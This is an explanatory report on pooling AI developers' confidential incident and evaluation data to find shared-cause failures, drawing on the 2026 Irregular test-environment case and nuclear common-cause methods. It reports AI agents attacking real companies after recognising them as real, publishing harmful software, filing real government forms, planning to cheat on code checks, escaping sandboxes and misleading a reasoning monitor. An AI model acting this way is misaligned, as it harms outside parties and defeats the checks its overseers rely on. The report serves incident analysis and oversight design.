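# Pooling confidential incident data across AI developers to detect correlated failures

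## What it means to pool confidential incident data

Companies that train frontier AI models, the most capable models currently available, keep private records of what goes wrong with them. Pooling means combining several developers' records so that someone can analyse them together and look for failures that occur in different places but share a cause.

In an invented example, developer A is testing an AI agent, a system that acts on a computer rather than only answering questions, and the agent loads a web page that the test environment should have blocked. An engineer finds a mistyped setting, corrects it and closes the ticket. At developer B, the activity log of a long test has a gap of eleven minutes, and the team blames a full disk. Developer C gets a puzzled email from a small company about traffic coming from C's network, concludes that somebody has stolen a password, and changes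 it. Each explanation is reasonable. But the three events fall within nine days of each other, all three developers rent test environments from the same supplier, and the supplier updated its software the day before the first event. No developer can see this connection alone, because nobody at A knows about the gap in B's log and nobody at C knows who else rents from the supplier.

The tickets give the analyst a signal, a pattern strong enough to justify an investigation. They do not prove that the update was at fault, because test environments often malfunction and, among enough tickets, some will cluster by chance. If the investigation traces the problems to the update, the update is a common cause. The developers' dependence on one supplier is a shared exposure, which existed before anything went wrong.

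### Incidents, near misses and evaluation data

A pool needs to define an incident broadly, as an event in which an AI system caused harm or crossed a limit its operator had set. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, counts several kinds of harm: injury to people, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. Laws use narrower categories, such as the "serious incident" of the EU AI Act.

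There was little agreed language for the other half, the crossing of limits, until October 2026, when the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. It defines a "control incident" as an occurrence in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The limit may be explicit or implicit, and the incident need not affect anyone outside the firm. A "control near-miss" is an occurrence that did not become a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so".

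"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. If an attacker hides a command in a web page and the agent obeys it, the agencies treat the action as instructed, and so do not regard it as the primary cause of a control incident. That is sensible for their purpose, but a pool should also include these cases because they can share a cause. If agents at three developers obey hidden commands because one widely used filter is faulty, a pool restricted to control incidents would contain none of the three failures.

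The agencies also separate control incidents, in which an AI system is the source, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or its information is the target. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts a control incident that occurred while Anthropic was testing a model on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there, filing 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. The department processed none of them and said that its systems had stayed secure. A security team watching for intrusions might well have had nothing to log. By contrast, if a thief copies user data from a developer's servers with no agent involved, that is only a cybersecurity incident. One event can also be both. GovAI's *Improving Frontier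 AI Incident Reporting Regimes* discusses such a case, in which OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The definitions are harder to apply to the invented tickets. Developer A's stray page is probably a near miss. Developer B's missing eleven minutes count as neither an incident nor a near miss until somebody finds out what the agent did during them, but B's ticket is still one of the three that make up the pattern.

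Evaluation data are the results and transcripts of tests of a model's abilities or behavior. They belong in the pool partly because a score can hide what happened. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes a test in which an OpenAI agent's plan to cheat by skipping checks on the code was visible in its chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. Test records also supply the denominator for incident rates, the amount of use or testing in which the incidents occurred, which matters because five escapes in fifty runs call for a different response than five in five million.

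### Pooling, reporting, sharing and response

Pooling confidential incident data differs from information sharing, incident reporting and incident response. People in the field often use "incident reporting" and "information sharing" interchangeably. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) distinguishes the three activities by timing, direction, purpose and participants. Its publisher, the Frontier Model Forum, is an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

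| Activity | Who is involved | When | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Developers, researchers and governments exchange findings | Continuously | Learning and prevention |
| Incident reporting | One firm notifies an authority | After an event that meets a set threshold | Oversight |
| Incident response | The affected firm's teams, sometimes with outside help | While the event unfolds | Containment and recovery |
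| Pooling | Several firms' records go to one custodian, the body that holds and analyses them | Continuously, and for minor events too | Finding patterns across firms |

Reporting and sharing can both supply data to a pool, but neither creates one by itself. According to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), serious incident reports under the EU AI Act trigger individual investigations and go to different parts of the EU system, and nobody has a mandate to consolidate them. An authority could hold all three of the invented tickets and, without comparing them, be no more able to detect a correlated failure than A, B or C.

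Deciding which events to report is another difficulty. The Frontier Model Forum argues that formal reporting should cover only clearly defined events, because too many minor reports would make the serious ones hard to find, and that voluntary sharing suits near misses better. That may be right for an authority that must read and answer each report, but a pool needs the minor events too, since a common cause may not have produced any serious ones yet. The Forum's members have had a voluntary sharing agreement since March 2025, but exchanging warnings about a known flaw is different from searching every developer's unexplained events for a flaw that nobody has noticed.

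The design of an incident report can make it easier to pool with others. In November 2026, CISA changed its form for ordinary cyber incidents so that analysts could spot attacks that might be linked (Pogorelec, 2026, *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked*).

### What public databases leave out

Pooled confidential data would supplement the existing public collections of AI incidents. The main ones are the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combines these three into a set of 9,001 distinct incidents recorded between January 2016 and September 2026.

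Nearly all of this comes from the press. The two smaller collections accept submissions from the public, but *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) says all three datasets consist of incidents reported in news media. Journalists favour events with a victim and a story, so they are unlikely to report that an agent loaded a page it should not have loaded. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) argues that the databases are therefore likely to miss technical events in which nobody died, and adds that a report can take weeks or months to enter a database.

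Companies add little to the public record themselves. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 of the incidents to the US securities filings of the companies that had provided or deployed the systems, and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of them. This figure is an imperfect measure of how open companies are, because securities law requires them to disclose only what a reasonable investor would consider important.

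Mengesha and colleagues illustrate how much an incident database can miss. They estimated that in 2024, chatbots encouraged the user or failed to discourage them in 2.4 million US conversations where the user sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They found two matching entries for that year in the AI Incident Database. Their estimate rests largely on figures that OpenAI published about ChatGPT, and it is rough because it assumes that other companies' chatbots behave the same way. But even if it is a hundred times too high, the database contains almost none of these conversations.

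The estimated share of relevant conversations that went badly fell from roughly 60% in 2024 to a third in 2025, even though matching entries rose from two to twelve. The number of bad conversations also rose, to an estimated 4 million, but the total number of relevant conversations rose faster, from about 4 million to 12 million. Without that total, which only the companies can measure directly, the risk per conversation would seem to have risen when it fell.

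AI companies hold much more incident data than they have published. Mills (2026) reported in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in late September 2026. An unknown share of these may prove trivial. CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) reports that many of the companies' own researchers think hundreds or even thousands of escapes from test environments may have occurred over the summer. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that after the first prominent case, at OpenAI, developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed before. This suggests that at least some of the evidence was already in the logs before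 anyone knew to look for it.

Private records have detail that press reports lack. Ezell and colleagues say an investigator needs activity logs, system documentation and information about an agent's tools to establish a cause, and they note that public databases usually lack sensitive material such as chains of thought and browser histories. Private records are not necessarily complete, however. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was only rolling out a new process for reporting safety issues internally in September 2026.

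### Why the private records are sensitive

The detail that makes an incident record useful also makes it risky to share. An attacker can use a log to learn how an agent crossed a limit, just as an investigator can, and the risk lasts until every firm with the same weakness has fixed it.

Explaining the cause of an incident can also require a developer to reveal how it builds its models. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues quote OpenAI's explanation that several changes to training had each looked beneficial but may together have caused the flattery. A full explanation would describe OpenAI's training methods, which its competitors would want to know.

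Pooling logs can also expose users, because the logs contain what they wrote. Removing details that show which person or firm a record came from (de-identification) helps, but Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information that had supposedly been removed from the data.

Legal liability may be the hardest obstacle. Sean McGregor began the work that became the AI Incident Database in 2018, expecting companies and governments to contribute their own records. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) concedes that this shared system has not materialised as hoped, and blames product liability law. A court can order a company to hand over a candid account of how its product hurt somebody, which is the evidence a plaintiff's lawyer needs. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about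 two thousand similar suits pending. McGregor's explanation is based on experience rather than a survey of companies, but it is consistent with another observation in the essay, that many firms collect user complaints and bug reports while avoiding the words "harm" and "incident". A custodian that asks only for "incidents" may therefore receive very little, even from firms that keep relevant records.

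In *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, a presentation from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, Turri (2026) proposes a mandatory repository for first-hand, validated reports, under federal oversight. It would include a de-identified channel through which engineers could describe failures without fear of reprisal.

### The argument for pooling

The case for pooling AI incident and evaluation data requires five premises. Premises 1 and 2 give a reason to want a pool, and premises 3 to 5 concern whether one would work.

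1. Developers' failures share causes. Firms buy from the same suppliers, run the same software and hire the same outside testers, and one testing firm's error did reach four developers. If failures at different firms were independent, a pool could still help to count rare events, but any common cause that it appeared to reveal would be a coincidence.

2. One developer's records do not reveal this. Sidhu and colleagues observe that the signs of an incident may lie scattered among partner companies, cloud providers and firms that build on a model, and that no single actor can see them all. Where a developer can trace the fault from its own logs, a prompt warning to the others would do, and nobody needs a pool.

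3. Developers would report fully enough. The pool can tolerate omissions so long as they do not hide the pattern. With three tickets there is little room for that: if B and C keep theirs back, A's mistyped setting is all there is to see. Companies still decide how, when and what to report after such events, as Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, put it.

4. The records can be compared. Developer A would file its ticket under configuration errors, B under storage faults and C under stolen credentials. A search by category would never bring them together, whereas a search by supplier would, provided that all three had recorded the supplier's name and the date of the update.

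5. A custodian would find the pattern and act in time. The Frontier Model Forum warns that being able to receive reports is not the same as being able to act on them. Somebody has to notice the three tickets, establish that the update is to blame, and get the supplier to withdraw it before a fourth developer installs it.

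## How one testing firm's error reached four AI developers

In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real companies' computers during tests built by one firm, Irregular. The case is good evidence that failures at different developers can share a cause. It is weaker evidence that finding such a cause requires pooling data, because Anthropic found this one in its own records.

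### The fault and its discovery

Irregular is a start-up with offices in Israel and the US that developers hire to test how well their models can hack. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a made-up company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Testers switch off some safeguards to find out what the model could do for an attacker, which is safe only if the network is sealed. In these tests the models could reach the internet, although they had been told they could not. In one exercise the made-up company also shared its name with a real website. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the shared name to human oversight, explaining that the domain was little known and that the initial check of the name did not find it.

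It is less clear why the tests had internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) cites a misunderstanding between the company and Irregular. *Google's AI hacked three companies in testing* (Sabin, 2026) cites a source who said that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures for tests that typically did allow internet access. EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* reports that Dan Lahav, Irregular's chief executive, said in November that nobody had configured the isolation controls for the tests and that time was short. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations. These accounts may all be true, but they call for different fixes, because correcting a setting would not prevent a similar misunderstanding between Irregular and its next client.

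*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) dates all the incidents to May, but only Google's are known to have happened then. Anthropic's earliest was in January and its others began in April, while Meta's was in early July. OpenAI gave no date.

There is no sign that anyone noticed the fault until late July. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had breached Hugging Face in an incident unrelated to Irregular. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to start searching its own test transcripts on July 23. It reviewed 141,006 runs, and by the next day it had found three incidents across six runs. On July 27 it told Irregular, which, by Anthropic's account, had not known about the fault. Irregular told OpenAI on July 29 and says it notified all the relevant developers in late July. Constantin's account begins with Irregular's warnings and so omits that Irregular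 learned of the fault from a customer.

### Seven weeks of disclosures

Anthropic published its findings on July 30. OpenAI (2026) followed on August 4, adding that Irregular had told it of related incidents at other developers. Meta confirmed its own case on August 5, and its spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Two days later, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) sent Meta a letter pressing it on whether its own containment and monitoring were adequate.

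Because all three developers had named Irregular, reporters connected the cases within days. According to Cyber Daily, Irregular told Reuters that Meta's incident came from the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of 'misconfigurations'* noted that Irregular's website also listed Google as a customer. The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* reported that Irregular declined to give details when a reporter asked whether other clients had been affected.

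Google had already learned of its incidents at the end of July and decided that they did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). It confirmed them on September 18, after the Wall Street Journal had reported them. Irregular then told Sabin that they arose from the same security issues as the other developers' cases. In its August post, Irregular had said it was publishing only after public comments from "all relevant customers", which cannot have been right because Google's statement came weeks later.

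| Date in 2026 | Developers | Irregular | Affected companies | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to early July | No sign that any had noticed | Unaware, according to Anthropic | The two that Anthropic first reached had detected nothing | Nothing |
| July 23–27 | Anthropic finds three incidents | Learns of them from Anthropic on July 27 | Anthropic reaches two and keeps trying a third | Only the separate Hugging Face breach |
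| July 29–31 | OpenAI learns on July 29, Google at the end of the month | Knows that several clients are affected | No new information | Anthropic's three incidents, from July 30 |
| August 4–5 | OpenAI and Meta disclose | Calls the three developers' cases one issue; will not discuss other clients | OpenAI says that those affected by its model know | Three developers and their shared tester |
| September 9 | Anthropic discloses a fourth incident | No new statement | Anthropic says it has notified everyone affected | The January incident |
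| September 18 | Google confirms | Says that Google's case is the same issue too | Google says it has contacted those affected | All four developers |

### What Anthropic's first search missed

The AI agent that Anthropic had used to search for the July transcripts missed a set of tests that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered this in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator that was to investigate the incidents. The January break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, occurred in one of the missed tests.

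Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, more than three thousand times as many as before, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

That is fairly reassuring, although it relies on Claude to judge the conduct of other Claude models. Anthropic also tested a separate monitor that reads a model's reasoning for signs of reckless behavior. It found that the monitor would have missed the most worrying of the four incidents, because the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation misled the monitor too.

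If a custodian had asked Anthropic in early August for every such incident, Anthropic would have reported three in good faith. The custodian would therefore need to ask again whenever a developer improved its search, and to record which transcripts each search had covered.

### What a pool would have changed

Before July 23, a pool of incident reports would probably have contained nothing about this fault, even if every developer had reported everything it knew. As far as anyone has disclosed, no developer had recorded the break-ins, and neither Irregular nor the two companies that Anthropic first reached had noticed them.

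A custodian that held the test transcripts and searched them for internet traffic in tests that were supposed to have none might have found the fault in January or April, early enough to prevent Google's and Meta's incidents. But Anthropic could have done this search alone at any time, and it took two days when it finally did. Nobody had a reason to look in the spring. A duty to submit evaluation data might have provided one, and so might a routine check by each developer.

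Pooling would have made it easier to see where the fault lay. Irregular says that models from several of its customers targeted the same real domain. If the records had named the domain and the tester, a custodian that saw this domain in two developers' transcripts would have had strong evidence that the fault lay with the test rather than with either developer.

OpenAI received the warning two days after Anthropic told Irregular, and a custodian would hardly have been faster. But this depended on both firms passing on embarrassing news. Irregular in particular had a commercial reason to keep quiet, though Anthropic's public statement would have alerted Irregular's other clients soon afterwards. A custodian with a list of each tester's clients could have warned them without relying on either firm.

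Lahav says Irregular fixed the problem the same day. If the January fault was the same one, he must mean the day Irregular learned of it, because the incidents span more than five months. In that case, the delay was in finding the fault, so the quick repair is not an argument against a pool.

By August, the developers known to be affected had already been warned, so from then on a pool would mainly have let people outside those firms learn about Google's case sooner. That has some value, because publicity can uncover faults. OpenAI's disclosure of a different incident led Anthropic to find this one.

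A custodian could also have established how many incidents there were. Irregular's August post gave no total and traced the issue to a single test scenario, but Anthropic says each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem* that several incidents with the same root cause are still separate incidents, and that outsiders could not check anything in the post. Someone with logs from both Irregular and its clients could resolve the discrepancy and find out whether the fault affected anyone besides the four developers.

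### Supplier failure or shared tendency

Constantin sees the case as a lesson about managing suppliers rather than about AI, because it came from one misconfigured test environment and not from four companies losing control of four models. Irregular also thinks the case reveals nothing notable about any particular model, because the real website was so poorly secured that most frontier models would find it easy to exploit. The poor security explains why the models were able to break in, but not why some carried on after signs that their targets were real.

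The models behaved differently. Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems. Google says the model stopped when it recognised that the systems were real, and it reportedly took no information. Google's head of security engineering said that "the model acted appropriately" (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*). Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 accessed information and changed a website's database. OpenAI's model broke into a real website, apparently mistaking it for the exercise's target.

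Anthropic has published far more detail about its own models. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four runs, continuing each time after it acknowledged in its reasoning that the company was real. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public repository, and 15 real systems ran it. An unreleased research model attacked one company and stopped after concluding that the target was real.

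In July, Anthropic described these events as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning a fault in the models' own aims or conduct. It withdrew this judgment in September, after researchers reran the models from various points in the transcripts with altered evidence. Mythos 5 behaved much the same when the researchers made it clearer that the environment was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model continued its attack in most reruns, so its original decision to stop may have been luck. Opus 4.7 was significantly less likely to proceed when there were hints that nobody had authorised the attack. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had pursued the task recklessly.

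This is a reason to be cautious about Google's verdict on Gemini. Gemini was right to stop, but Anthropic's research model also stopped, and that looked much less impressive after the reruns.

Two other cases from the summer suggest that the tendency does not depend on Irregular's error. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, which deliberately allowed models internet access to download tools, models from OpenAI and Anthropic acted outside the limits of the exercise. OpenAI says that the institute identified 19 such events, two of which involved its model GPT-5.6 Sol. In the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw, whereas models in Irregular's tests did not need to break out. A pool would have to allow incidents to be grouped in more than one way, because a count of incidents caused by Irregular should exclude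 both cases, while a study of how models behave when a task leads them beyond their limits should include them.

The Irregular cases alone may not be enough to infer a shared tendency, because similar instructions could produce similar mistakes even in models with little else in common. In similar exercises, the models were instructed to attack and told that they had no internet access. Anthropic's prompts also set no limits on where to search.

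The two readings are compatible. A sealed network would have prevented every break-in at Irregular, and so would models that stopped to check whether they were allowed to attack what they had found. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks outside testers to verify the isolation before every test, and to tell models not to use the internet instead of telling them that they have no access. These measures make another incident less likely but do not remove the models' tendency to attack without checking. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, were still willing to do so about 30% of the time. The newer models always said first, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so they might behave better on a real network.

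How common the behavior is across developers remains unknown, partly because the published rates use poor denominators. Anthropic counted six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500, and Irregular says that incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. Both totals probably include many runs in which the model had no reason to look outside the exercise. In at least two of Anthropic's incidents, the model looked elsewhere after it had trouble reaching its intended target. A more useful rate would be how often each model attacked a real system when it was stuck and could reach one, and that rate might be far higher. No developer can compare this rate across companies using only its own records. Irregular may be able to, since it tested models from all four, but its August account doesn't include these numbers.

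## When failures are correlated and when they only coincide

Failures at two developers are statistically dependent if learning that one has happened changes the probability of the other. Suppose each developer has a 5% chance of a particular failure in any quarter. If the failures are independent, both developers will have it in 0.25% of quarters (0.05 × 0.05). If both have it in 2% of quarters, the failures are correlated, but the correlation alone does not show why. For example, two companies' language models may give the same wrong answers to exam questions far more often than expected by chance, either because both learned from the same web pages or because the questions are misleading.

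Failures at different developers can have a common cause. For example, the tester Irregular failed to seal its tests, which let four developers' models reach real companies. Failures can also spread from one firm to the next. If another developer had owned one of the 15 real systems that ran Claude Mythos 5's harmful software, that developer's failure would have resulted from Anthropic's, even if the two firms shared no supplier. Some failures merely coincide. Two developers might lose their monitoring logs in the same week, one because a security certificate expired and the other because an engineer deleted the wrong folder.

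Nuclear engineers have studied these distinctions since the 1970s because reactor safety depends on backup equipment, which is little use if it fails along with the equipment it backs up. Rausand's *Common Cause Failures* defines a common-cause failure as one in which two or more items fail within a specified time from a single shared cause, so that the system may not work. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) adds that there must be a coupling mechanism, which exposes several components to the same cause. In the three invented tickets, the coupling is the developers' reliance on the same supplier. Fixing the faulty update would end that incident, but the developers would still be exposed to the supplier's next bug unless the coupling changed.

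### The beta-factor model

The beta-factor model is the simplest way to quantify correlated failures. In this model, β is the share of a component's failures that have a common cause. A developer might have two safeguards, a filter that screens requests and a monitor that watches what the agent does. Each fails with probability 0.01, and harm follows only if both fail. If the failures were independent, both safeguards would fail with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or once in 10,000 attempts.

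Now let β = 0.1, so that a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from something that disables both, such as a flaw in a model on which both rely. Both can then fail in two ways:

- The common cause strikes, with probability 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001.
- Each fails for its own reasons, with probability (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.000081.

The total is about 0.00108, nearly eleven times the independent figure, and almost all of it comes from the common cause. Adding a third safeguard with the same flaw would only lower the probability to about 0.0010, whereas three independent safeguards would all fail only once in a million attempts. Halving β would help much more, lowering the joint probability for the original two safeguards to about 0.0006.

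To estimate β, an analyst has to count ordinary failures as well as shared ones. If 100 failures of a safeguard include ten with a common cause, β is 0.1, but a custodian that received only those ten would estimate β as 1. This is another reason for a pool to collect records of ordinary failures.

The model also assumes that a common cause makes every component fail. This is reasonable for two safeguards but poor for six developers, because a bad update may affect only the firms that have installed it. Engineers therefore also use an alpha-factor model, which separately estimates how often one component fails alone, how often two fail together, how often three do, and so on.

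### What six developers' records can show

Suppose six developers each have an independent 5% chance of a given failure in a quarter. The probability that exactly k of them have it is C(6, k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(6−k), where C(6, k) is the number of ways to choose k developers out of six. The probability that four or more have it in the same quarter is about 0.000086, or once in nearly 3,000 years. If there is also a common cause with a 1% chance each quarter of affecting at least four developers, it will do so about once every 25 years on average. Both percentages are made up for illustration.

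| Developers with the failure in one quarter | Independent failures only | With the common cause as well |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 72.8% |
| One | 23.2% | 23.0% |
| Two or three | 3.3% | 3.2% |
| Four or more | 0.0086% | 1.0% |

The common cause makes the bottom row about 117 times as likely and hardly changes the others. A developer that sees only its own failure therefore learns almost nothing about whether a common cause exists. But an analyst who sees four developers fail in the same quarter, and who initially put the chance of a common cause at 10%, should raise it to about 93%.

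That is still short of proof, and it relies on the 5% being right, but the risk will vary. Suppose all developers test heavily in half of all quarters, when each has a 9% risk of the failure, and lightly in the rest, when each has a 1% risk. The average is still 5%, but four or more developers will fail together about five times as often as the table shows, even without a shared fault. A pool needs denominators to allow for this. Small clusters are weaker evidence. Two or more developers would share a given failure by chance in about 3% of quarters, so a custodian that tracked 200 unrelated kinds of failure should expect six or seven such clusters every quarter.

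### Old failures that come to light together

The calculation assumes that the custodian knows when failures happened. Often it will know only the dates they were found, and firms tend to find old failures around the same time because one firm's disclosure prompts others to look, as OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic.

This can mislead an analyst badly. Suppose again that each of the six developers has an independent 5% risk of the failure each quarter, but that nobody looks for it for two years. By then each developer has about a 34% chance of having at least one such failure in its logs. If a news story prompts all six to search, the probability that four or more report the failure in the same quarter is about 10%. That is some 1,200 times the probability when developers notice failures immediately, and ten times the probability under the common cause in the table. A burst of reports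 after a famous incident is therefore poor evidence of a common cause unless the reports include when each failure occurred.

Nuclear analysts have a partial remedy. NEA's *General Coding Guidelines* (2012), which set out how countries should record common-cause failures, call for the date of detection and, where possible, the "latent time" between occurrence and detection. In one example, workers left temporary flow strainers in several pipelines during a plant's start-up. Inspectors found the strainers in successive years, but the guidelines classify the errors as close together in time because the workers made them all during start-up.

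With the strainers, an analyst who looked only for failures discovered together would have made the opposite mistake and missed the connection. The Irregular break-ins took place over more than five months, so an AI incident pool should record when a faulty condition began, when it first did damage, and when someone noticed it.

### How the nuclear industry pools its failures

The guidelines belong to the International Common-Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE), which several countries started in 1994 and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) has run since 1997. *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project* (Chatri, Azhar and colleagues, 2026) reports that nine countries now take part, with 202 reactors between them, or about 48% of the world's. The database holds 2,197 events. In 173 of these, every redundant component failed. A given group of similar components,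 such as the emergency diesel generators at one plant, has a recorded event only about once a century, so even a country with many reactors sees too few events to study alone.

In most of the countries, the nuclear regulator or a body acting for it submits the data. A contractor checks that each record follows the guidelines and runs the database. The exchange collects two kinds of record. The first covers a group of components and provides the denominator. It lists who made them, how often the plant tests them, how long they were observed and how many independent failures there were. The second describes an event, which can be a complete breakdown, partial damage or an early sign of failure. Near misses would be similarly useful in an AI pool.

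For each event, the analyst writes an account, then codes the cause and the coupling separately. The analyst also rates how close together the failures were, how badly each component was impaired and how likely it is that they share a cause. The guidelines illustrate a "medium" rating with two sticking valves. One seemed to have worn out and the other was misaligned, but bad maintenance instructions might have caused both faults. An AI pool could use such a scale for the many events whose causes nobody has established. It should be wary of the rule that the analyst must rate the chance of a shared cause as "high" if a report gives no information about causes. That may be prudent for a reactor, where the components are near-identical and the danger is in underestimating β, but in an AI pool it would make many coincidences look like common-cause failures.

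Only contributors can see the data, and their access depends on how complete their submissions are rather than how large. A country that submits all its experience with diesel generators from 1990 to 2010 gets everyone else's for the same years, however few reactors it has. ICDE treats confidentiality as a precondition for the project, and its public reports do not give access to the raw data. NEA's *Summary of Phase VII of the International Common-Cause Data Exchange Project* (2019) describes individual events but leaves out plant names, system codes and dates. It reports that at one plant, sandblasting outside the diesel building polluted the air supply and damaged both emergency generators. At another, an error in a test procedure disabled the automatic start of every generator.

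Those two cases are fairly typical. Almost 60% of the complete failures that NEA had collected by late 2017 involved human failure, such as an inadequate procedure or poor maintenance. Chatri and colleagues say that nobody could have established how important human action was, compared with manufacturing defects, without combining many sources. NEA also found that common-cause failures caused by plant modifications disabled the entire group of redundant components 22% of the time, compared with about 10% for all common-cause failures. It suggests modifying redundant components at different times, so that a mistake does not reach all of them. The same advice would suit developers who install a supplier's update on the day it comes out.

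Most of the people who credit the exchange with these insights work for it or for its members, and they don't estimate how many failures it has prevented. But its central budget is small. NEA's *International Common-cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project* puts it at €150,000 a year for 2019 to 2022, on top of what each country spends on its own data collection.

Sustaining submissions has been harder. NEA reported a significant fall in submissions in 2019, and the project now has nine member countries, down from twelve in the phase that ended in 2018. The data are also difficult to compare, even after three decades of common guidelines. Chatri and colleagues warn that one country may require reports of minor damage that another does not, so analysts have to discard some of the data before calculating failure rates.

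Two differences limit the exchange's lessons for AI. First, the exchange is slow. According to Chatri and colleagues, data exchange starts one and a half to two years after the first draft of a guideline, and the final report takes another two to four years. That is fast enough for learning which kinds of mistake defeat redundancy, but too slow to have warned Google or Meta about Irregular. Second, the exchange mainly studies failures that strike several components in one plant, whereas an AI pool would also look for failures that strike several firms. The exchange can still find wider patterns, as NEA did when it analysed 87 events that affected more than one reactor unit.

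The exchange's newest data, on digital control equipment, may be the most relevant. It includes only ten common-cause events, but five of them disabled every redundant unit, compared with 8% of events overall. Ten events are too few to estimate a reliable rate, but the result is unsurprising because identical copies of a program contain identical bugs.

### Do different AI models fail alike?

Equipment from different manufacturers can still fail together. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, pools failure data on diesel generators from several manufacturers and notes that even generators of different designs will probably share an environment and maintenance practices. AI models from different developers similarly have suppliers in common, but the models themselves may also be more alike than one would expect from different developers.

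In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, pairs of models agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. In a second set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, most of which had more options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company agreed more often than others, but accuracy had a larger effect in the first set. Belonging to the same company added about two percentage points to the agreement rate, while raising either model's accuracy by one standard deviation added about five.

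In one pair that stood out, a Google model and a model from Writer, a smaller AI company, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them, but agreement that high almost certainly reflects a shared exposure rather than coincidence. It could be detected because both models' answers were available question by question.

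A raw agreement rate can exaggerate how similar good models are, because two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1% even if they are independent. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for this. The basic formula is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

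so if those two models were both right or both wrong on 91% of questions rather than the expected 82%, κ would be 0.5. Their own version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and takes account of how confident each model is. They divided 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its band. The more capable models made more similar mistakes, and harder questions did not explain much of the trend.

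Goel and colleagues also found that models used as judges give higher marks to models that resemble them, even after controlling for accuracy. A custodian that used one AI model to search every developer's logs might therefore overlook failures that its model shares.

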